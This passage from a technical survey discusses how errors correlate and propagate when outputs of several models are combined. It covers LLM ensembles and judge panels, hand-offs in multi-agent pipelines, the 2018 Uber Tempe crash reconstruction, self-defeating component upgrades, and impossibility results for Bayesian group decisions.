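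Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three ways of phrasing the prompt. If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share about $F_1F_2/T$ failures. Programs from different models shared far more than that, and programs from the same model shared even more.

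A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The calculation treats every test for a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from difficult tests rather than similar reasoning. But when Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code, they found that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

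The choice of models affected the benefit of voting much more than the choice of programming language or prompt did. A developer who wants components that make different mistakes should therefore start by using different models. The developer can then expect some improvement from voting, but the combined system still needs testing because the models' failures are not independent.

### Nine judges

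*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the same problem in language models that judge text. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, and the answer that most of 100 human annotators gave counted as correct.

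For comparison, the study simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulation accounted for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority accuracy if errors were independent | about 94% | about 92% | about 96% |

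The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.391, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22. The majority vote was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. A panel is therefore useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but it was hardly better than the best judge on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets.

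All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. Item difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the actual and the simulated majority on MNLI, or about twice as much when the items were divided more finely by difficulty.

Human annotators often disagree about this type of question, and the study deliberately included many items on which they did. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. This concern applies less to another test, in which judges picked the better of two responses. The panel was about 93% accurate on that test, but the effective number of votes was still only 2.0.

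In the study, better ways of combining the votes made little difference. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, even with access to the correct answers. This is a strong reason to look for judges that make different mistakes before looking for a better way to combine their votes.

### Estimating reliability without correct answers

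Developers often don't have the correct answers they need to measure how reliable each component is. If the components' errors are independent, their agreement rates can be enough to estimate it.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is true. Let $b_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

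$$2a_{ij} - 1 = b_i b_j.$$

Three models give three agreement rates and therefore three equations. Solving them for the first model gives

$$b_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

For example, suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $b_1$ is 0.8 and model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. The agreement rates would be the same if the models were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the developer must also know that the models are better than guessing.

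*A Jury, Not an Electorate* uses a related method for questions with more possible answers. It starts with a guess about each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how probable each answer is. It then updates each model's reliability to match the average probability of the answers that model gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If a model has reliability $\pi$ and there are $m$ other candidate answers, its vote gets the weight

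$$\log\frac{\pi m}{1-\pi}.$$

With four candidates, a model with a reliability of 0.9 gets three times the weight of one with a reliability of 0.5. A model with a reliability of 0.25, which is no better than guessing, gets a weight of 0. Below 0.25, the weight is negative, so the model's support counts against an answer.

When each model answers the same question repeatedly, the method adds up the weighted frequencies of each answer across models. The winner can be an answer that no model gave most often. Suppose one model gives X 50% of the time, Z 45% and Y 5%, while an equally reliable model gives Y 50%, Z 45% and X 5%. Z has the highest combined frequency. Choosing Z is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, because both models gave Z often and each rarely gave the other's most frequent answer.

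The study tested the method with nine models of up to three billion parameters on 1,560 questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and everyday situations. The combined answers were right 2.0 percentage points more often than those of the best single model. The method sets its weights without using correct answers, yet it performed about as well as the same rule with weights fitted to them.

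The paper proves that, when questions have at least three possible answers, the pattern of agreement among models determines how reliable each model is if four conditions hold. At least three models must do better or worse than random guessing. A model that answers wrongly must be equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Each model's reliability must be the same on every question, and the models' errors must be independent given the true answer. The proof does not require models to be better than guessing, whereas the calculation for yes-or-no questions does.

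Real models violate these conditions. One of the weakest models overall in the study was the best at school mathematics, so using a single reliability estimate for all subjects gave it too little influence on the mathematics questions, where it was most useful. A developer could estimate reliability separately for each subject, but would then have fewer questions for each estimate.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous because the method can treat them as evidence of reliability. Suppose all three models in the yes-or-no example are right 70% of the time. Model 1's errors are independent of the others', but models 2 and 3 come from the same base model and agree on 95% of questions. Model 1 agrees with each of them on 58%. The formula estimates accuracy at about 97% for models 2 and 3 and about 58% for model 1. A weighted vote based on these estimates would give almost no weight to the only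 independent model. The study also tried an extension in which related models can tend toward the same wrong answer, but kept independence as the default assumption. Checking a few hundred answers by hand would expose the problem, since models 2 and 3 would be right on only about 70% of them.

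## Passing outputs along a pipeline

When a component in a pipeline makes a mistake, the next component often has only that mistaken output to work from, whereas in an ensemble correct components can outvote the mistaken one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a step that is reasonable given earlier results but gives a wrong answer because one of those results was wrong. Correcting that earlier result would make the answer right, or nearly right.

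Small error rates add up over a long pipeline. But a pipeline can also fail when every component does its job well, because a hand-off can leave out information the next component needs.

### What a hand-off leaves out

Suppose a model reads a smudged parcel label and finds three possible destination cities. A second model estimates the probability that a parcel sent to each city will arrive by Friday.

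| Destination | Probability from the label | Probability of arrival by Friday | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Lille | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| Lens | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The probability that this parcel arrives by Friday ($F$) is the sum of the products over all destinations $d$:

$$\Pr(F) = \sum_d \Pr(d)\,\Pr(F \mid d) = 0.455.$$

If the first model passes on only "Lyon", the second model outputs 0.9, and a system that accepts anything above 1/2 will promise delivery by Friday. The system would not promise this if the first model passed on all three destinations. Neither model made a mistake, since Lyon is the most probable destination and 0.9 is the right figure for Lyon.

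Passing on "Lyon, with probability 0.4" would tell the second model how uncertain the city is, but not enough to calculate the probability of arrival by Friday. The other 0.6 could belong to cities with fast or slow deliveries, so that probability could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.96. *LProp* (2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, arguing that a confidence score omits the alternatives an agent would need to revise a judgement later. Describing the alternatives in full makes the next agent's input longer and more expensive.

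A compromise is to pass on only the best few candidates. *Cascaded Markov Models* describes a pipeline for analysing sentences in which each layer passes on every hypothesis at least $1/\theta$ times as probable as the best one, along with its probability. With $\theta = 2$, the label reader would pass on all three cities, but with $\theta = 1.5$ it would drop Lens. If the second model rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 1, it would get 0.57 for arrival by Friday, which is again on the wrong side of 1/2.

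Alternatives are also useful when a later component has evidence that the first one lacked. Suppose a caller orders some boxes, and a speech recogniser that treats "fifteen" and "fifty" as equally common words gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.6 and "fifty" 0.4. The next component has the customer's records, in which orders for fifty are nine times as common as orders for fifteen. Combining the recogniser's probabilities with the records gives "fifty" a probability of $0.4 \times 0.9 / (0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1)$, or about 0.86. A component that receives only the word "fifteen" can at best flag the order as unusual.

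A hand-off can also drop the conditions on an output, as when "the parcel will arrive on Friday if the flight leaves on time" becomes "the parcel will arrive on Friday". If the hand-off drops the source, the next component cannot check the claim or notice that two reports rest on the same evidence. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) criticises the common practice of passing predictions as bare numbers and argues that a prediction should come with information about the model that produced it and how to use the prediction.

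The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a system can keep an uncertainty value but lose the record of what it applies to. For example, an invoice reader may assign 99% confidence to the amount and 60% to the due date. If it passes on only "confidence: 0.8", the next component cannot identify which field needs checking.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses "confidence laundering" to mean hand-offs that remove the doubt from a decision before another component uses it as a premise. It proposes attaching to the decision a representation taken from the first model's internal state, which could hold more information than a score or a sentence. This seems hard to use when the components come from different companies, and a person couldn't read the representation to find out what the doubt was about.

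### When probabilities are enough

In the example of the two coins, the probabilities were correct but left out all the relevant information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a practical version. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. If there are two equally common types, both agents report a 50% chance of a match, but they could find out for certain by telling each other the types.

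They measure the loss by comparing how uncertain the answer $Y$ remains in each case:

$$\Delta = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $S$ is the information that all the agents share, $P$ is the agents' probabilities and $U$ is all their private evidence. If $\Delta$ is 0, the probabilities are as useful as the evidence. In the connector example, $\Delta$ is one bit, which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question.

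One test used 60 pairs of orders and products, where capacity and temperature could also matter. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 pairs, while passing on the specifications did so for all 60. Two of the three models tested, both from the Qwen family, had output exactly the right probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped.

Probabilities were enough in another test, where three agents each had a sensor reading about the same machine. Each reading was 70% reliable, and the sensors' errors were independent given the machine's true state. Multiplying the evidence, with a correction for information the agents shared, recovered the exact answer in all 32 possible cases. A developer can therefore pass on probabilities when the components have separate evidence about one fact, but has to pass on the findings themselves when the answer depends on how they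 fit together.

The sender may not know which findings the receiver needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual with 16 or 64 error codes and another agent the code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), 74 of 100 answers were correct when the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit. All 100 were correct when the second agent first sent its code. But a small Gemma model left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and this method then worked no better than sending the manual.

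Passing on everything does not fully solve the problem either. A compressed manual with 1,024 entries fit into 256 tokens, but the model that received it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it could use more tokens for reasoning. These are artificial tasks with small models, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary business documents, but the mathematical limit on what probabilities can convey applies to models of any size.

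### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Self-driving cars usually have a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the system calculated in the last seconds before the crash.

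The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it associated with that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle's usual goal, for instance, was to continue along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

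| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
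| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors followed the woman from the first detection until the impact. Her movement across the road was evidence of where she was going, whether the system classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. But each time the system changed its classification, it discarded that evidence when predicting her path. The uncertain classification led to a false prediction that she was standing still.

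The lost history only partly explains even the failure to predict her path. According to the NTSB, the system also failed because it never classified her as a pedestrian and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The table shows that a little history was not enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the class had briefly stayed the same, the system predicted movement along the lane because that was the path it used for vehicles and bicycles.

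Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash with software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained many other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

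The NTSB instead named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

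Uber's design also gave little protection when a prediction failed. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The crash is good evidence that a hand-off can discard vital information, but the hand-off was only one of several failures.

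### Passing on several classes

Researchers have since tried passing on the probabilities of several classes instead of only the most likely class. For example, perception may give an object a 40% chance of being a pedestrian and a 35% chance of being a cyclist. If only the most likely label is passed on, a small change in these probabilities can switch the label and completely change the predicted path, whereas the same change need not affect the prediction much if both probabilities are passed on.

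*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that most forecasting methods used only the most likely values from perception and were often overconfident. Their method passed on the uncertainty about objects' positions and movements and gave better-calibrated predictions. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) found that passing on class probabilities helped when the classification was uncertain, without reducing overall accuracy or adding computational complexity.

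*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting models that differ mainly in whether they receive class probabilities. Each model predicted five possible paths per road user, and its error was the average distance between the actual path and the closest of the five. Class probabilities reduced this error from 0.72 to 0.63 metres for three-second forecasts and from 5.62 to 5.00 metres for eight-second forecasts. The eight-second result was only slightly better than the 5.17 metres obtained by assuming that each road user moves at a constant velocity.

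Shah and colleagues also connected both models to the same planner and found that driving was smoother with the model designed to use class probabilities. But these tests used nuPlan, a collection of driving scenarios that does not include class uncertainty. They cannot show directly how much a planner gains from receiving perception's uncertainty, so the evidence for better driving is weaker than the evidence for better forecasts.

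### A wrong figure in a four-agent pipeline

Language-model agents usually pass their outputs on as text, which can make a wrong figure harder to recognise at each step. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text.

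In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes it to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report. The reviewer is right that the report is consistent, but without the filing it cannot tell that the report is false.

Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions about real filings. A program inserted 346 errors into the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They tested two ways of finding the errors after each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any source documents, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference data, including the correct answers, excerpts from the filings and the researcher's original output.

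| Errors found after | GPT-4o | Comparison with reference data | Either method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Errors became harder to find, especially once the analyst had turned raw figures into calculated ones. GPT-4o's results also show why plausibility is a poor test, since a cost that is 13% too high can look normal for a large company. However, some of the decline in detection may come from errors that later agents left out of their text, so the 23.7% that neither method found at the end were not necessarily all in the final reports.

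A second experiment compared three versions of the pipeline: one without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three hand-offs. The checks used the same kind of numerical comparison. At the hand-offs, they also marked wrong values and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each hand-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
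| Inserted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not establish this, because the check at the end could only flag errors, with no later agent to remove them. The improvement from 60.7% to 58.4% is therefore probably due to chance. A fair comparison would send a flagged report back for correction.

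Such a check might work fairly well. In the first experiment, the comparison with reference data still found 67.1% of the errors after the last stage, slightly more than after the writer, and a system could try to correct the errors it finds this way. This result is at odds with Singh and Pawar's argument that by the end of the pipeline the information needed to verify a claim no longer exists in a usable form.

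The experiment gives much better support for checking early. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. A developer who can run only one check should therefore compare the figures with their source before any other agent uses them.

The later checks are probably more useful than they look from these numbers. The third caught only 10.7% of the errors, so Singh and Pawar infer that 89.3% escape at that point. But the 10.7% is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of them were still in the writer's text, so the third check caught roughly two fifths of the errors that remained. Singh and Pawar also multiply the shares that the three checks missed, which predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but 16.2% did. The multiplication is doubtful because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught.

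The lower quality rating for the version with checks at the hand-offs should also be treated with some caution. The rating measured internal consistency without reference to the correct figures, so it could not reward accuracy. The version with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than the one without checks, even though the end check did not change any reports, which suggests that the ratings vary considerably by chance. Still, the corrections did leave gaps in the reports. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong value but the next agent did not insert the right one.

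The agents were GPT-4o-mini in the first experiment and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second, both small and now old models. Newer agents with access to the filings might catch many more errors by themselves. The experiment left out errors smaller than the ones it inserted, which would be harder for a program to distinguish from rounding. It also didn't test a pipeline that passes structured data with a source for each figure, which might prevent much of the problem without extra checks.

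### Improvements that make the system worse

Developers often try to improve a pipeline one component at a time. This can fail because other components have adapted to the old version. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to outputs that are correct only 70% of the time, and the next component has learned to act whenever it receives 0.9. If a developer corrects the model's calibration, the model assigns those outputs 0.7 and the next component stops acting on them.

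Retraining the next component solves that problem, but retraining does not always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes a model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after the developer retrains the later model on the new outputs.

They explain how this can happen by splitting the later model's error into three parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model and $w$ the trained later model. Let $w_1$ be the best possible later model for the outputs of $v$, and $w_2$ the best one of the type that the developer has chosen. If $L$ is the average error and $L^*$ the lowest error that any system could achieve from the original data, then

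$$L(w,v) - L^* = \bigl[L(w_1,v) - L^*\bigr] + \bigl[L(w_2,v) - L(w_1,v)\bigr] + \bigl[L(w,v) - L(w_2,v)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the upstream error, which comes from information that the earlier model did not pass on. It can grow when the two models have different tasks. For example, an image model may get better at separating cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same description, which makes its descriptions less useful to a later model that has to distinguish breeds.

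The second bracket is the approximation error, which can grow if the new outputs contain more information but in a pattern too complicated for the later model, such as a curved boundary for a model that can only draw straight lines. The third is the estimation error, which grows if the later model could learn the new pattern in principle but has too few training examples.

When two models feed a third, the upstream error also includes a compatibility error, which depends on how well the two fit together. Suppose two models look for damaged parcels and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 damaged parcels, the first misses 15 and the second misses a different 10. A third component that flags a parcel if either model does will find all 100. A developer then replaces the first model with one that misses only 10, but they are the same 10 that the second model misses. The system now misses 10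 damaged parcels, although one component has improved and the others are unchanged. Retraining the third component cannot help, because neither model's output contains any sign of the damage. Shared mistakes are as harmful here as they are in a majority vote.

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. One model estimates disparity, or how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so a program can convert the disparities into distances. Separate models then detect cars and pedestrians.

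They first trained the disparity model to minimise errors in distance, then trained a new version to minimise errors in disparity. In testing, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained the detectors for each version and measured their average precision, where higher is better. The table gives the results for three-dimensional detection with two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

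| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby ones | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby ones | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The new disparity model was more accurate for objects within 20 metres and less accurate for those further away. Most cars in the data were relatively far away, so car detection probably suffered from larger upstream errors. The differences for cars are only about one point. Whether the new version was an improvement also depends on the measure used, since a developer who had judged the disparity model by errors in distance might not have preferred it.

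The result for pedestrians is more surprising because the test included only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had trouble learning from noisier images of distant pedestrians. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model gave better results with both, which supports their explanation. However, Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score, while Frustum PointNet rose from 43.0 to 46.1.

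Training all the models together could avoid some of these failures, but it is often impossible, for instance when a cloud provider owns one of them. Wu and colleagues suggest restricting the form of a model's outputs, for example by keeping them calibrated, so that an update changes less for the models that use those outputs. Sculley and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the old version until developers have tested the new one, which means maintaining two versions. With either approach, developers need to test the complete system after every update, because testing a component alone cannot reveal a self-defeating improvement.

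### Predicting how far an error will spread

Testing the complete system for every possible error takes a lot of resources, so it would help to predict the result from tests of individual components. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a model called REPA that does this for groups of language-model agents in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

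REPA uses these scores to estimate two sets of weights for each agent. One set predicts how much the agent's input changes, given the inserted error and the changes in the messages it receives. The other predicts how much its output changes, given the change in its input. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the weights along each route from the inserted error to the final answer and adds up the results for all routes.

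Suppose there is only one kind of error and the first agent passes on 0.8 of a change. Two agents read its output. One passes on 0.5 of what it receives, and the other passes on 0.25. The final agent passes on 0.6 of what it receives from each. The predicted effect is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ of the original change. The calculation shows which agent reduces the error most and which route carries most of it.

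Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six workflows, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. On new questions, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final change directly from the inserted error. Part of REPA's advantage may come from taking into account where the error entered the workflow, since the regression used the same weights for every entry point.

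REPA is better at ranking situations than at predicting the size of an effect. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression, a much smaller advantage than the correlations suggest. In a test on ten subjects, the rank correlation was 0.93 for questions about DNA and 0.82 for questions about photosynthesis, but the average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. A developer could use REPA to decide which agent to examine first, but shouldn't treat its output as the probability of a wrong answer.

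The measurements have weaknesses too. The language model that scored the changes for these predictions was told about the inserted error and instructed not to treat that information as evidence. In a later check with a different scoring method, its scores agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on invented content (0.60). REPA also assumes that effects add up in proportion, but an agent may ignore a small contradiction and change its whole answer because of a larger one.

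The same experiments suggest that errors sometimes survive less often than they did in the financial pipeline. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when false information reached only one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the agents' shared input. Later agents in these workflows also received the original question, and several workflows let agents compare answers, so they had more opportunity to recover from one agent's mistake than from a mistake in the shared input.

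Yu and colleagues also used a related calculation to choose which agent to repair. They replaced the instructions of one or two agents so that they stopped doing their work, which reduced accuracy to about 0.17. Restoring the instructions of the one agent the calculation selected raised accuracy to about 0.31, almost as high as the intact system's 0.32. The calculation compares the faulty run with a healthy run on the same question, so a developer needs records from before the fault appeared.

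## Choosing an action from the combined outputs

Most systems eventually have to act on their components' outputs, and the right action depends on what is at stake as well as on what is probable. Decision theorists measure the stakes with utility, a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of its utilities in the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state $s$:

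$$EU(a) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Suppose that staying at home has a utility of 4 for a customer if the parcel comes and −6 if it doesn't, while going out has a utility of 0. Staying at home has an expected utility of $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 6 = 3$ under the model that gives Friday delivery a probability of 0.9, and −4 under the model that gives it 0.2. The linear pool gives it 0.55, which makes the expected utility of staying at home −0.5, so the customer should go out.

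Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any choice. A system that averages utilities from different components must therefore put them on a common scale first.

### Averaging actions and averaging beliefs

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle with a free lane on either side. One component outputs "steer left" and another outputs "steer right" by the same angle. Either action would be safe, but the average of the two angles sends the car straight into the obstacle. Both components may have rated going straight as the worst option, but the average uses only each component's top-rated angle.

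Averaging actions is harmless for some problems. If two components recommend heating a room to 19 and 21 degrees, 20 is probably a sensible compromise. When the loss is the squared distance from the ideal temperature, the best action for any distribution is its mean. The mean of a linear pool is the average of the components' means, so averaging the actions gives the same result as averaging the beliefs and then choosing. More generally, if utility is a concave function of the action (its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points), the average action is at least as good as picking a recommendation at random. The obstacle violates this condition because it makes utility dip between the recommended actions.

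A safer approach is to average the beliefs first and then choose. Suppose a van can take a shortcut on the left, which is open only in state A, or one on the right, which is open only in state B. It can also take the main road in the middle, which is slower but always open.

| Route | Utility in A | Utility in B | Expected utility at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
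| Middle | 8 | 8 | 8 |

One component treats A as certain and selects the left short cut, while the other treats B as certain and selects the right one. By either component's estimate, taking the main road between them would mean a loss of 2. At least one component is wrong, and if the system can't tell which, it should take the main road. That is the best choice as long as the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the system needs good evidence about which component to trust before it takes a short cut.

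The middle course overrules both components without overruling any preference they share, since one would rather go left and the other would rather go right. This is always true of a linear pool if the components have the same utilities. With weights $w_i$,

$$EU_{\text{pool}}(a) - EU_{\text{pool}}(b) = \sum_i w_i\bigl[EU_i(a) - EU_i(b)\bigr],$$

so if every component expects more from $a$ than from $b$, the pool does too.

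The logarithmic pool has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, two sub-agents each gave a probability of 0.11 that the default would not happen, but their logarithmic pool gave only 0.066. Both sub-agents would pay 0.10 for a bet that returns 1 if the default doesn't happen, but an agent using the pool would refuse it.

### Refusing what every component prefers

Components may also have different utilities, for instance if each is an assistant that acts for a different person. Averaging can then lead a system to reject an action that every component prefers.

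| | Probability of the state | Utility if it holds | Utility if it doesn't | Expected utility of acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Component 2 | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both would prefer acting to a safe option that each values at 0.2, but a system that uses the averages would choose the safe option. Pooling the probabilities differently would not change this, because the average utility of acting is 0 in either case.

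The utilities don't have to cancel out so neatly. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice gives the first of two states a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7. Option $x$ is worth 10 and 3 to Alice in the two states, and 2 and 9 to Bob. Option $y$ is worth 1 and 6 to Alice, and 9 and 2 to Bob. Alice expects 4.4 from $x$ and 5.0 from $y$, and Bob expects 4.1 and 6.9, so both prefer $y$. But averaging their probabilities and utilities gives $x$ an expected utility of 6 and $y$ 4.45.

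### The impossibility of Bayesian group choice

Replacing the averages with a cleverer formula doesn't solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that choose by maximising expected utility and meet three conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities.
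- If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if every member would prefer another available one.

They proved that the group must then always copy one member's probabilities.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* reaches a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. The group and each member have a probability distribution and a utility function that gives an outcome the same value in every state. If all members prefer one option to another, the group must prefer it too. If the group has two members with different probabilities, and neither member's utilities are a rescaled or reversed version of the other's, the group must copy both the probabilities and the utilities of one member.

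No method can meet a slightly stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer an option if at least one member prefers it and the others are indifferent. Even copying one member fails, because that member may be indifferent when another has a preference.

The two components in the table satisfy Mongin's assumptions, since they have different probabilities and both value the safe option at 0.2. They also show why the result holds. Respecting unanimity forces the group's expected utility to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, apart from a constant. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the weights, the group must mix the members' utilities in state $s$ in the ratio

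$$a_1 \Pr\nolimits_1(s) : a_2 \Pr\nolimits_2(s).$$

With equal weights, this ratio is 9 to 1 if the state holds and 1 to 9 if it doesn't, so the group's values would have to reflect mainly component 1's in the first case and component 2's in the second. The group can value each outcome the same way in every state only if the ratio is constant, which requires the components to have the same probabilities or one of them to have no weight.

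One way to avoid this problem is to let the group's values depend on the state. The group can then add up its members' expected utilities, which leads it to act in the example. But Mongin points out that the group's preferences then can't be uniquely separated into beliefs and values. A system built this way could choose an action but could not report a probability for the state.

Vaguer beliefs don't remove the problem either. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets members treat many distributions as plausible to different degrees. If the members' values are sufficiently diverse, a group that respects unanimity can give weight to all of them only if they share a most plausible distribution, so even a slight difference in beliefs can force the group to ignore someone.

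### Unanimity for opposite reasons

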